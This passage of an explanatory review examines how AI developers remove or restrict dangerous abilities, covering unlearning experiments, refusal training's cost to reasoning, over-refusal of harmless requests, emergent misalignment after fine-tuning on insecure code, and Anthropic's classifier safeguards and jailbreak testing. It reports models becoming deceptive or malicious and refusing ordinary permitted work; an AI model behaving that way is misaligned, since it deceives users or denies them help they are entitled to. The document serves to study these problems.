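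Proud and Fram had less success when they tried to find the right weights before editing them. They tried four such methods, and none clearly beat edits that ignored location. One broke a small model into components and looked for those whose removal would suppress a given fact. Weak edits left the fact in place, and strong ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text. The search also sometimes picked the same components for different facts. Another method lowered accuracy on film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to harm nearby film facts. Edits made with a third, PISCES, seemed to resist retraining, but so did several edits to randomly chosen features, so the researchers couldn't attribute the resistance to the choice of features.

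### The same subject in six different models

These failures have two possible explanations. Virology and immunology, or Perl and Bash, may depend on each other so heavily that no network could have one without the other. Or ordinary training may have mixed them together even though they could have been kept separate. Wybitul and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether this mixing matters.

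The researchers used SGTM to steer biology knowledge into a small set of weights in six models, applying it for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each model's training. They didn't delete those weights afterwards, and they gave the unlearning methods no information about where the biology knowledge was. To check that the steering had worked, they compared each model's final activations on biology text with those on other text. The activations differed more in models that had received more steering, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

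They then applied three unlearning methods. The first trains the model to predict biology badly and everything else well. The second is RMU. The third trains on the text to keep while pushing the weights as far as possible from their starting values, so that capabilities the text doesn't reinforce tend to fade. They compared the damage once each method had raised loss on biology by 0.4, which means that the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before.

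The first two methods produced the fourfold reduction in damage to general text, and the third produced the 1.3-fold reduction. More heavily steered models generally suffered less damage, though under RMU the model with 20% steering did as well as the most heavily steered ones. In medicine, chemistry and the environment, the first method again did about four times as much damage in the unsteered model. The third method produced the same order, but the error ranges overlapped. RMU showed no clear order, perhaps because it did so little damage in these subjects that differences were hard to measure.

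This is better evidence about cause than a comparison of existing models, because the researchers chose how much to steer each model. The steering must have caused the difference in damage.

The experiment doesn't prove that entanglement was the reason. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have changed other properties too, and two seem particularly relevant. SGTM gathers biology into a few weights, so it changes where the knowledge is as well as how much it overlaps with the rest. It also limits how much biology the model learns. In the earlier experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a fully steered model was already poor at biology before any deletion. A rise of 0.4 from a worse starting point may not mean the same loss of knowledge. A stronger test would compare models that know the same amount of biology and store it in the same small number of weights, but differ in overlap.

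### Two more hopeful methods

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, report removals with almost no side effects. SCALPEL adds a small adapter to each layer and trains it to shrink the gap

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

on the target task, until the model no longer prefers the right answer. A penalty keeps the adapters nearly silent on general text. On a Llama model with a billion weights, this lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points in translation and in analogies, 21 in common sense, 28 in moral reasoning and 43 in working out who did what to whom in a sentence. Average accuracy on a set of 24 tasks went from 50% to between 47% and 50%, and general text prediction hardly changed. Eight other ways of choosing which parts to alter did worse, some of them disastrously.

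Here too, the average could hide a large loss in a neighbouring skill. The method also only partly removed the targeted abilities, and Fu and colleagues, who mainly wanted to learn how models store abilities, didn't test whether the removed ones could be recovered. They might be, since a model trained to favour neither of two answers may still have what it needs to tell them apart.

Their conclusion that each ability occupies only a few directions among the model's weights is doubtful. They base it on the finding that very small adapters worked best. In the common-sense test, a small adapter lowered accuracy by 21 points and one twice the size lowered it by only 3. But the larger adapter could have made the same changes, so its smaller effect must come from a failure in training.

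Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, deals with neighbouring subjects directly. The method begins with harmless questions that closely resemble harmful ones. It records the activations they produce at a given layer and finds the directions that account for 95% of their strength. If the columns of V are those directions, the matrix

P = I − V·Vᵀ

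removes them from any activation. The method then allows only changes to the weights of the form ΔW·P. For an activation h made up entirely of protected directions, P·h is zero, so the layer's output stays exactly the same. In the last quarter of the layers, the protected directions took up only about 8% of the space, which left plenty of room for the edit.

On Qwen3.5-4B, the trained version of this method cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 17.9% to 1.5%, and the model still answered all the matching harmless requests. That test doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, the model's score fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the edit changed its willingness to answer much more than its capability. Another model, SmolLM3-3B, almost never refused harmful requests before or after the edit.

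On a third model, Granite-4.2-3B, the target score did fall substantially, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but the general exam score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Ronchetti points out that the general score fell whenever the target score dropped by much. Protecting the directions that matter for harmless cybersecurity questions evidently didn't protect everything else.

Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning formally passed a recovery test. After 100 steps of retraining, Qwen3.5-4B had regained less than half of the points it had lost. An ordinary edit without the protection lost half its effect within 30 steps. But the protected edit had lowered the score by only 1.2 points, or about 24 of 1,987 questions, a margin Ronchetti acknowledges is narrow. With so little to recover, the test can't show how well a substantial removal would withstand retraining.

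### Inseparable, or mixed by training

Dangerous abilities can be separated from useful ones in at least some models. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models of the same design and size. Subtracting the unfiltered model's weights from the filtered model's gives an edit that would turn the unfiltered model into the filtered one, with much less knowledge of the target and the same general abilities. This edit is far better than any that unlearning has produced, but unlearning methods can't produce it, and the only known way to get it is to train the filtered model.

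The experiment on six models supports the same conclusion. If biology were inseparable from the rest of Wikipedia, different training shouldn't have cut the damage from removing it to a quarter. The theoretical inequality about entanglement is compatible with this result, because the minimum damage it sets depends on the overlap in a particular network, and training can change that overlap. Proud and Fram also partly blame pretraining for scattering related ideas across shared weights, and they plan to try routing subjects into removable parts.

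The case is weaker for skills. Nobody has shown that any kind of training can make a model good at Bash and Python but slow to learn Perl, and the closest evidence suggests that it can't. Marosi and Antal withheld nearly all text on Rust from a model, and it later learned the language from far less text than a new model would need. Some of the ability that the model recovered after eight Perl examples may have been ordinary programming skill, which no developer would want to remove. Better training could stop an edit that targets Perl from damaging Bash, but it probably couldn't make Perl hard to relearn.

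For such cases, Proud and Fram suggest disrupting a model's ability to link the many steps that a dangerous project usually involves. This might be easier than erasing each piece of dual-use knowledge, but they haven't tested it yet. For now, they conclude that unlearning alone can't justify releasing a model's weights. A developer who wants removal to be easy has to prepare for it before training, when it may not yet be clear which abilities will be dangerous.

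## What training a model to refuse costs its other abilities

Developers usually leave a dangerous ability in the finished model and train the model to refuse requests to use it. Refusal training is meant to change only the model's behavior, but it can also make the model worse at harmless tasks, such as competition mathematics.

The simplest way to train a model to refuse is to fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals. With reinforcement learning, a grader rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and, ideally, for helping with harmless ones.

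Training a model to refuse can disturb unrelated skills because it changes weights that also produce every other answer. Since refusals are short, the model may learn to reason too briefly on problems that need long reasoning. It may also learn too broad a rule, such as refusing any request that contains the word "kill", including a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

### Early measurements of the alignment tax

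Researchers have been measuring these losses, known as the alignment tax, since 2021, and the early results conflicted. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported severe losses in small models. But after training, its models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did better on tests without worked examples in the prompt and equally well on tests with them. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) found a negligible loss on MMLU, a general exam. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found substantial losses in reading comprehension, common-sense questions and translation, and these losses grew as the model's answers scored higher with its graders.

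Alignment training can still weaken a model's other abilities. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a full set of human preferences lowered its average on five general tests from 76.9 to 71.5. Training on a random subset lowered it only to 74.8 but achieved 84% of the full set's improvement in alignment.

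That training was meant to make the model more helpful, not to make it refuse. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that capability control accounts for most of the alignment tax, but this model lost more than five points without any capability control.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

The largest reported losses are in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-Instruct to reason at length. That training had made the model much better at mathematics and science, but also much more likely to answer harmful questions.

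Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned all of its weights on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, going through the set five times. They compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, the model's reasoning before each refusal is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the model thinks through each request at length before answering. The table gives all scores in per cent:

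| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH500 | Average | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

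DirectRefusal cost the model 31 points and left it worse at reasoning than before it learned to reason. SafeChain cost only seven points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. (The AIME scores are noisy, because the test has only 30 questions.)

Two other reasoning models built on the same base each lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal training. After SafeChain training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost one point and LIMO-32B lost eight. LIMO-32B also became no safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

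Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. They acknowledged that they hadn't tried reinforcement learning, and later experiments have avoided most of the loss in reasoning even with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why the experiments disagree

One difference is the source of the text the model learns to imitate. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that this was why training on them did so little damage to the DeepSeek model they tested. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by having a model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before it was trained on them.

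The main model tested, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Training on DirectRefusal lowered this to 18.5%, while training on a rewritten version of DirectRefusal lowered it only to 48.7%. The model answered 96.3% of harmful requests safely after training on the rewritten version, compared with 99.5% after training on the original. *ThinkSafe* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which the model generates its own safety examples.

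Including reasoning steps in the examples doesn't solve the problem by itself. The examples in a dataset called R1-ACT include reasoning about what each request means and whether it is harmful, but training on them lowered the average to 21.1%. Rewriting those examples raised the average to 42.3%.

Xie and colleagues also increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600. The model's answers to mathematics problems became less like its old ones, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. With 600 examples, rewriting all of them instead of none raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include a run on 600 original examples, but accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. Single figures here may therefore be off by more than ten points, though the effect of rewriting is much larger than that.

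Another difference is how much of the model the training changes. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Xue and Mirzasoleiman used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a type of adapter that adds a restricted change to the original weights W:

W′ = W + (α/r)·B·A.

If W is a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, then B is 4,000 × r and A is r × 4,000. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its size. With r = 1, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

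Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on DirectRefusal. A rank-1 update was enough to make the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the originals. Earlier research found that one or a few directions in a model's activations largely control refusal, which would explain why such a small change is enough. Full fine-tuning changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, and the unnecessary changes probably weakened the models' other abilities.

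Their theory predicts that the damage to the original skill is roughly proportional to

(r − r_needed) / d,

where r_needed is the lowest rank that can teach the new behaviour and d is the number of directions over which the original skill is spread. On this account, a complex skill such as reasoning can tolerate a few unnecessary changes better than a simple one can. As the theory predicts, LoRA worked poorly on a model trained only to follow instructions. That model was also much smaller, with 1.5 billion weights, so its size may have been the reason. The theory also assumes that the inputs for refusal and for reasoning lie in perpendicular directions. It therefore assumes a good deal of separation between the two from the start.

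Results with LoRA also depend on the training examples. When Xie and colleagues tried a version of LoRA with the original DirectRefusal examples, the model's scores on three safety tests did not change, so the training seems to have had no effect. With the rewritten examples, the model gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful requests and lost no reasoning ability.

It also helps to keep training the model's other skills at the same time. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mixture with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. Their model scored higher than one given the same amount of ordinary training on both graduate science (76.2% against 71.5%) and software engineering (30.5% against 23.4%). There is no obvious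 reason for honesty training to improve programming, so part of the gain may be chance variation between training runs, but the results show no sign that the change weakened the model's other abilities. This wasn't pure refusal training, although the model did refuse more often.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep its test scores and still become less useful by refusing requests it should answer. Researchers measure this over-refusal with sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as XSTest and OR-Bench. Refusal rates on these sets are much higher than in ordinary use. *SafeSearch* (2025) cites rates above 90% on OR-Bench for Anthropic's 2024 Claude 3 models. In the experiment at OpenAI, refusals in everyday conversations rose only from 1.5% to 2.7%.

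Badly designed refusal training can do much more harm. Before refusal training, s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts, but after training on 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal it refused about half. After training on the full R1-ACT set, which includes harmless requests with helpful answers, it refused only 19%. It refused 56% when Xie and colleagues trained it on ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests.

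Making a given model more cautious tends to make it refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. *OPIUM* (2026) reports a test that strengthened refusal in Qwen2.5-7B by adding a fixed direction to its activations. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, while full answers to harmless but risky-looking requests fell from 56.3% to 38.4%. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the model lost about one full answer to a harmless request for each harmful answer prevented. In practice harmless requests are far more common, though few of them look risky. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found the same pattern with several directions. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was widest when the directions were added at moderate strength, and it closed as the strength increased.

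Comparisons between models show no trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which audited 21 models, reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of answering harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless requests and answered 0.3% of harmful ones, while Airavata refused 41% and answered 12%.

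The two findings are compatible. Making a model more cautious makes it refuse more of everything, but some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that gets better at this can answer fewer harmful requests and also refuse fewer harmless ones. The method in *OPIUM* improved both slightly, lowering harmful compliance to 27.5% and raising full answers to harmless prompts to 61.3%. Models could still improve a lot, since *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) reports that a small change of wording can turn an answer into a refusal even when the meaning stays the same.

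### When one bad habit spreads

Refusal training can spread beyond its target because models often learn broader inclinations than their training examples show. The most striking evidence comes from training a model in harmful behaviour instead of refusal. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of such answers in the original study was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards for interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

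*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that, in control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Both groups of insecure-code models practised writing flawed programs, so that skill alone can't explain the malicious answers. The groups differed in whether the assistant was deceiving the user.

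Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with four models. They had GPT-4o rate the models' answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned:

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
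| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

None of the four models had a detectable loss on MMLU. But the researchers used only 228 questions, and the estimates for GPT-4o and Qwen3 fell by about 2.3 points, so a small loss is possible. Models trained on insecure code did seem to get worse at playing a given character, answering the same question less consistently than before. Much of this inconsistency also appeared after training on secure code.

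A larger comparison also suggests that conduct can change while capability stays nearly the same. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that the training used up. A rise from 20% to 44%, for example, gives 0.3. Llama-3.3-70B had an average Δ of 0.31 and lost only 1.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original scores. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, lost 6.7, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability. Every model also gave more incoherent answers, which the researchers excluded.

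The effect is more common with some kinds of training data than others. Among 12 open models trained on insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only two, both very large. Domingues and colleagues found it in most of their models and saw no clear link with size, but most of their datasets contained something other than code, such as bad advice.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. In the runs where general conduct got worse, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill before the decline was measurable. A developer could therefore stop training early and keep most of the skill without the decline in general conduct.

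### Characters or similar-looking prompts

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training brings out a kind of character the model learned in pretraining. The paper identifies a "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o's activations. Pushing the original model along this direction caused malicious answers, and pushing misaligned models the other way suppressed them. Fine-tuning misaligned models on about 200 harmless examples also restored good conduct. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar directions in four open models and traces them to web documents about villains and domination.

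Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. In 12 experiments, trained models gave more malicious answers to prompts that were closer to the training data in the original model's representations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Models that were told to act evil showed no such pattern. Training examples with the same content caused about half as much misalignment, on average, when they were written as code instead of advice.

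The two accounts may be partly compatible, since training could make a character more likely to appear in familiar-looking contexts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about quick fixes. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to restore a model's conduct almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in answer length.

Good conduct can spread in the same way. When Jagadeesh and colleagues limited their 5% of conversations to health, the model's conduct improved on 17 of 19 tests in other areas, including cheating on programming tasks. These training experiments suggest that inclinations are harder to change one at a time than the correlations between test scores would imply. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different tests of conduct correlated at only 0.11 on average, compared with about 0.7 for tests of ability. Some inclinations do change separately,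 however. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive but hardly changed in most other ways.

### An unwilling model is still able

These experiments provide much stronger evidence about a model's conduct than about its capabilities. GPT-4o could already describe things like how to rob a bank before it was trained on flawed Python code, and the training changed when it would describe them.

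Refusal works the same way in reverse. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised s1.1-7B's average rate of safe answers from 38% to 89%. Ten examples can't have taught the model to recognise the many kinds of harmful request in those tests, so it must already have been able to, and the training connected that ability to refusing. The training didn't require it to forget the answers. Proud and Fram's geography model, for example, refused every question but could still usually pick the right answer from a list.

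Refusal training changes a model's willingness to use knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place, so its side effects don't show whether that knowledge could be removed without weakening other abilities. A rank-1 change can produce refusals without harming mathematics, but the model still knows both virology and immunology, so the result doesn't show whether the two are separable. Large losses don't show that abilities are inseparable, either. DirectRefusal halved a model's reasoning scores, but rewriting the refusals prevented most of that kind of loss, so the cause was the training method rather than a link between dangerous knowledge and mathematics.

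Refusal training can meet Proud and Fram's limit on damage, but it usually fails their limit on the target when the test includes further training. Domingues and colleagues note that even small amounts of harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals. A company that publishes its model's weights therefore can't rely on refusal to withhold an ability. A company that keeps them private can control who fine-tunes the model, and can add separate classifiers that block requests whether or not the model would answer them.

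## Released models with cybersecurity and biology restricted

Companies' published test scores for their restricted products show how restrictions affect models much larger than those in most experiments. But companies rarely train an unrestricted copy of a product for comparison, so a low score may have causes other than the restriction. Anthropic's 2026 releases provide two main cases. In one, the company tried to lower a model's cyber ability during training. In the other, it sold the same model with and without certain subjects blocked.

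### An attempt to lower cyber ability in training

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a group of organisations that defend important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It restricted access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. About a week later, the company released a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them while leaving its other capabilities alone. The announcement doesn't describe the method.

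The table compares Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.7, the versions before and after it, and Mythos Preview. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. CyberGym tests whether it can reproduce a known security flaw from a short description, and the Firefox test measures whether it can turn known crashes in that browser into a working attack. BrowseComp tests web research.

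| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | 80.8% | 87.6% | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| Reproducing flaws (CyberGym) | 73.8% | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Working attacks (Firefox) | 0.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 83.7% | 79.3% | 84.3% | 87.9% |

Anthropic's attempt to limit Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities appeared at first to succeed. Coding improved by almost seven points, which Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* treats as the main result of the release, while the CyberGym score fell slightly. gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7* reported that the company had deliberately constrained the model's cyber capabilities, but that claim goes further than Anthropic's own wording, and the scores don't establish it.

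A drop of 0.7 points is too small to mean much, because the two CyberGym scores Anthropic published for the same model, Opus 4.8, differ by as much (78.8% and 78.1%). On the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 did slightly better than Opus 4.6, and the rate of partial success rose from about 23% to at least 35%.

A better argument that the restriction worked is that Opus 4.7 scored lower on CyberGym than its coding gains would predict. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the coding score rose by 7.8 points and the CyberGym score by 5. Opus 4.7 already had most of the coding gain, so if the two abilities had risen in step, it would have scored about 78% on CyberGym, five points more than it did. But the same calculation for web research also gives a five-point shortfall, and Anthropic never said it wanted to make the model worse at searching the web, so a dip of this size can evidently happen unintentionally.

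To isolate the effect of trying to lower Opus 4.7's cyber ability, Anthropic would have to train a second version in the same way but without that attempt. The difference between the two models' cyber scores would show how well the attempt worked, and the differences on other tests would show how much it weakened other abilities. A comparison with Opus 4.6 can't isolate the effect, because it includes every other change the company made between the two versions. The improvement in coding doesn't show that the attempt did no harm, because coding might have improved more without it.

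Blocking requests had a far larger and clearer effect. Anthropic tested the same models with and without the classifiers that screen requests for cyber misuse, and nothing else differed between the runs. With the classifiers on, the CyberGym score fell from 73.1% to 7.1% for Opus 4.7 and from 78.8% to 1.0% for Opus 4.8, and neither model scored any points on the Firefox test.

### Strong cyber skills without cyber training

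A developer might hope to avoid a dangerous skill by simply not teaching it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, reports that the company didn't deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. It became much better at them anyway. These are its scores without classifiers, next to those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5:

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
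| Targets in which the model found at least a crash (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| Working attacks (Firefox) | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Simulated attacks with several stages (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic thinks the improvement probably comes from general gains in ability, which fits what Marosi and Antal found when they withheld practice in chess and Rust. Attacking software takes much of the same understanding as repairing it.

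The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is more encouraging for a developer who wants to hold back one skill. Opus 5 matches or even beats Mythos 5 on many general tests. It finds flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but turns them into working attacks much less often. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weakness in such areas partly to a lack of relevant training. This is plausible, but the two models may also differ in size and many other ways, so the comparison has the same problem as the one between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

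The gap also narrowed on longer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had an early version of Opus 5 attack a simulated company network from start to finish. The model succeeded in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once inside them. These networks had common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, and an attacker who can use these may not need to be good at writing new exploits. A developer who measured only exploit writing would have overestimated how much safer Opus 5 was than Mythos 5.

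### One model sold in two forms

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Both use the same weights, and Anthropic didn't try to make the underlying model worse at anything. It released Fable 5 to the public with safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. Members of Project Glasswing received Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cybersecurity restrictions.

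Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists four restricted areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI. Distillation means training another model on Fable 5's answers to copy its abilities. Because it is a way of using the model rather than a field of knowledge, Anthropic couldn't have restricted it by removing a subject from the weights.

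When a classifier detects one of these areas, the request normally falls back to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's apps tell the user about the switch. Developers who build their own products on Fable 5 have to turn fallback on, or they get a refusal with a reason.

According to Anthropic, early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The published scores mostly support this:

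| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| Harder coding (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The first two columns show the same model and differ only in the classifiers, so comparing them gives much better evidence than anything available for Opus 4.7. On three of the four tests, the classifiers lower the score by half a point or less.

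Terminal-Bench is the exception. Its tasks are ordinary programming and system administration, but the classifiers interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 had to finish them. Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5, which beat Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points. If the interrupted tasks had been typical, Fable 5 would have scored only about one point below Mythos 5. The stronger model may have an unusually large advantage on the interrupted tasks, or a model may do worse when it takes over halfway. Chance could also explain part of the larger-than-expected gap, since each score comes from only 445 attempts.

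Fallback still preserved most of the score. If the classifiers had ended those attempts without a fallback, and the tasks were typical, Fable 5 would have scored about 70% instead of 84.3%. A company with a good second-best model can therefore block more requests, for the same loss in performance, than one that has to refuse those requests.

### How the classifiers work and what they cost

Checking every request and answer with a large model would be expensive, so Anthropic screens for cyber misuse in two stages. The first is a probe, a small calculation on the activations that the main model produces anyway. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the exchange to a second language model, which decides, together with the probe's result, whether to block it. The average cost is roughly

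overhead = c_probe + q·c_classifier,

where c_probe and c_classifier are the costs of the two stages as shares of the main model's own computing, and q is the share of traffic that reaches the second stage. Suppose, for illustration, that the probe costs 0.1% and the second model 25%. If 4% of traffic reaches the second stage, the overhead is 1.1%. Sending everything there would cost about 25%.

The design comes from Anthropic's earlier work on Constitutional Classifiers. A "constitution" here is a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model uses the rules to write many examples of both kinds, and the classifier learns from those. The first version, which Anthropic described in early 2025, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Its successor, from January 2026, used the two-stage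 design and lowered the extra computing to about 1% and the refusal rate in ordinary use to 0.05%.

These figures show that screening can add little burden, but they don't apply to Fable 5's biology restrictions. The earlier classifiers looked for a narrow range of weapons-related content, while Fable 5's cover whole subjects and intervene in up to one session in 20. The two rates aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests, but most of the difference must come from how much Anthropic chose to block.

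Harmful requests are also rare, so even an accurate classifier will block mostly harmless ones. If 100 of ten million biology requests come from attackers, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will block 95 attackers' requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A classifier makes most of its mistakes on requests that resemble its target, so the restriction mostly affects closely related subjects, as it usually did when researchers altered the model itself.

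Jailbreaks are the equivalent of recovery tests for this kind of restriction. They are attempts to word or arrange requests so that the safeguards miss them. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in Fable 5, and over 1,000 hours of testing produced none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. In tests of Opus 5, which has similar classifiers, the company Trajectory Labs completed one harmful task in about 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to carry over easily to other tasks. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks entirely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

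Classifiers can also act late. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, they flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. A long project may look like ordinary programming until its purpose becomes clear.

### The people behind the average

A restriction that interrupts fewer than 5% of sessions overall can still affect a particular group much more. If 30 of every 1,000 sessions are about biology and the classifiers interrupt all of them, the overall rate is only 3%, but the product is useless to biologists. Anthropic later wrote that it had intentionally released Fable 5 in a similar state, with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model.

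Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it went further because it was worried about well-funded groups that might want help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work, as the virus-shell test had suggested. The company judged that Mythos 5 couldn't replace most world-class experts in developing new weapons, but that it could probably speed up a skilled team and improve its chances.

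Anthropic could have waited until it had a more precise classifier. It estimates that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone. The company therefore chose between two taxes, a delay for all users or a much worse product for biologists, and it took the second. (In November 2026 it chose delay, pausing general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.)

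Security researchers also complained about blocked work. Escape, a company that tests software for security flaws, says the problem is hard to avoid because defenders' requests can describe attacks. For example, a defender may ask a model to find a fault in a program's access controls and prove that an intruder could exploit it, so they can fix it before an intruder does.

The cyber classifier also blocks some programming tasks that have little to do with security. ProgramBench, for example, requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, the version a computer runs, without seeing the original code. Engineers do this when they have lost an old system's source code, and attackers do it to look for weaknesses. Fable 5's classifiers block this kind of task, so Anthropic reported ProgramBench scores only for Mythos 5.

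Anthropic designed Opus 5's safeguards differently. They let everyone search for flaws in source code, which a program's developers normally have, but still block the same search in compiled programs, which outsiders are more likely to have. Anthropic reports that these safeguards block much less defensive programming than Fable 5's and catch nearly as many harmful requests. The two kinds of search surely rely on much of the same knowledge, but a classifier can separate them because it only has to recognise which one a user is asking for.

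### A safeguard that weakened the model directly

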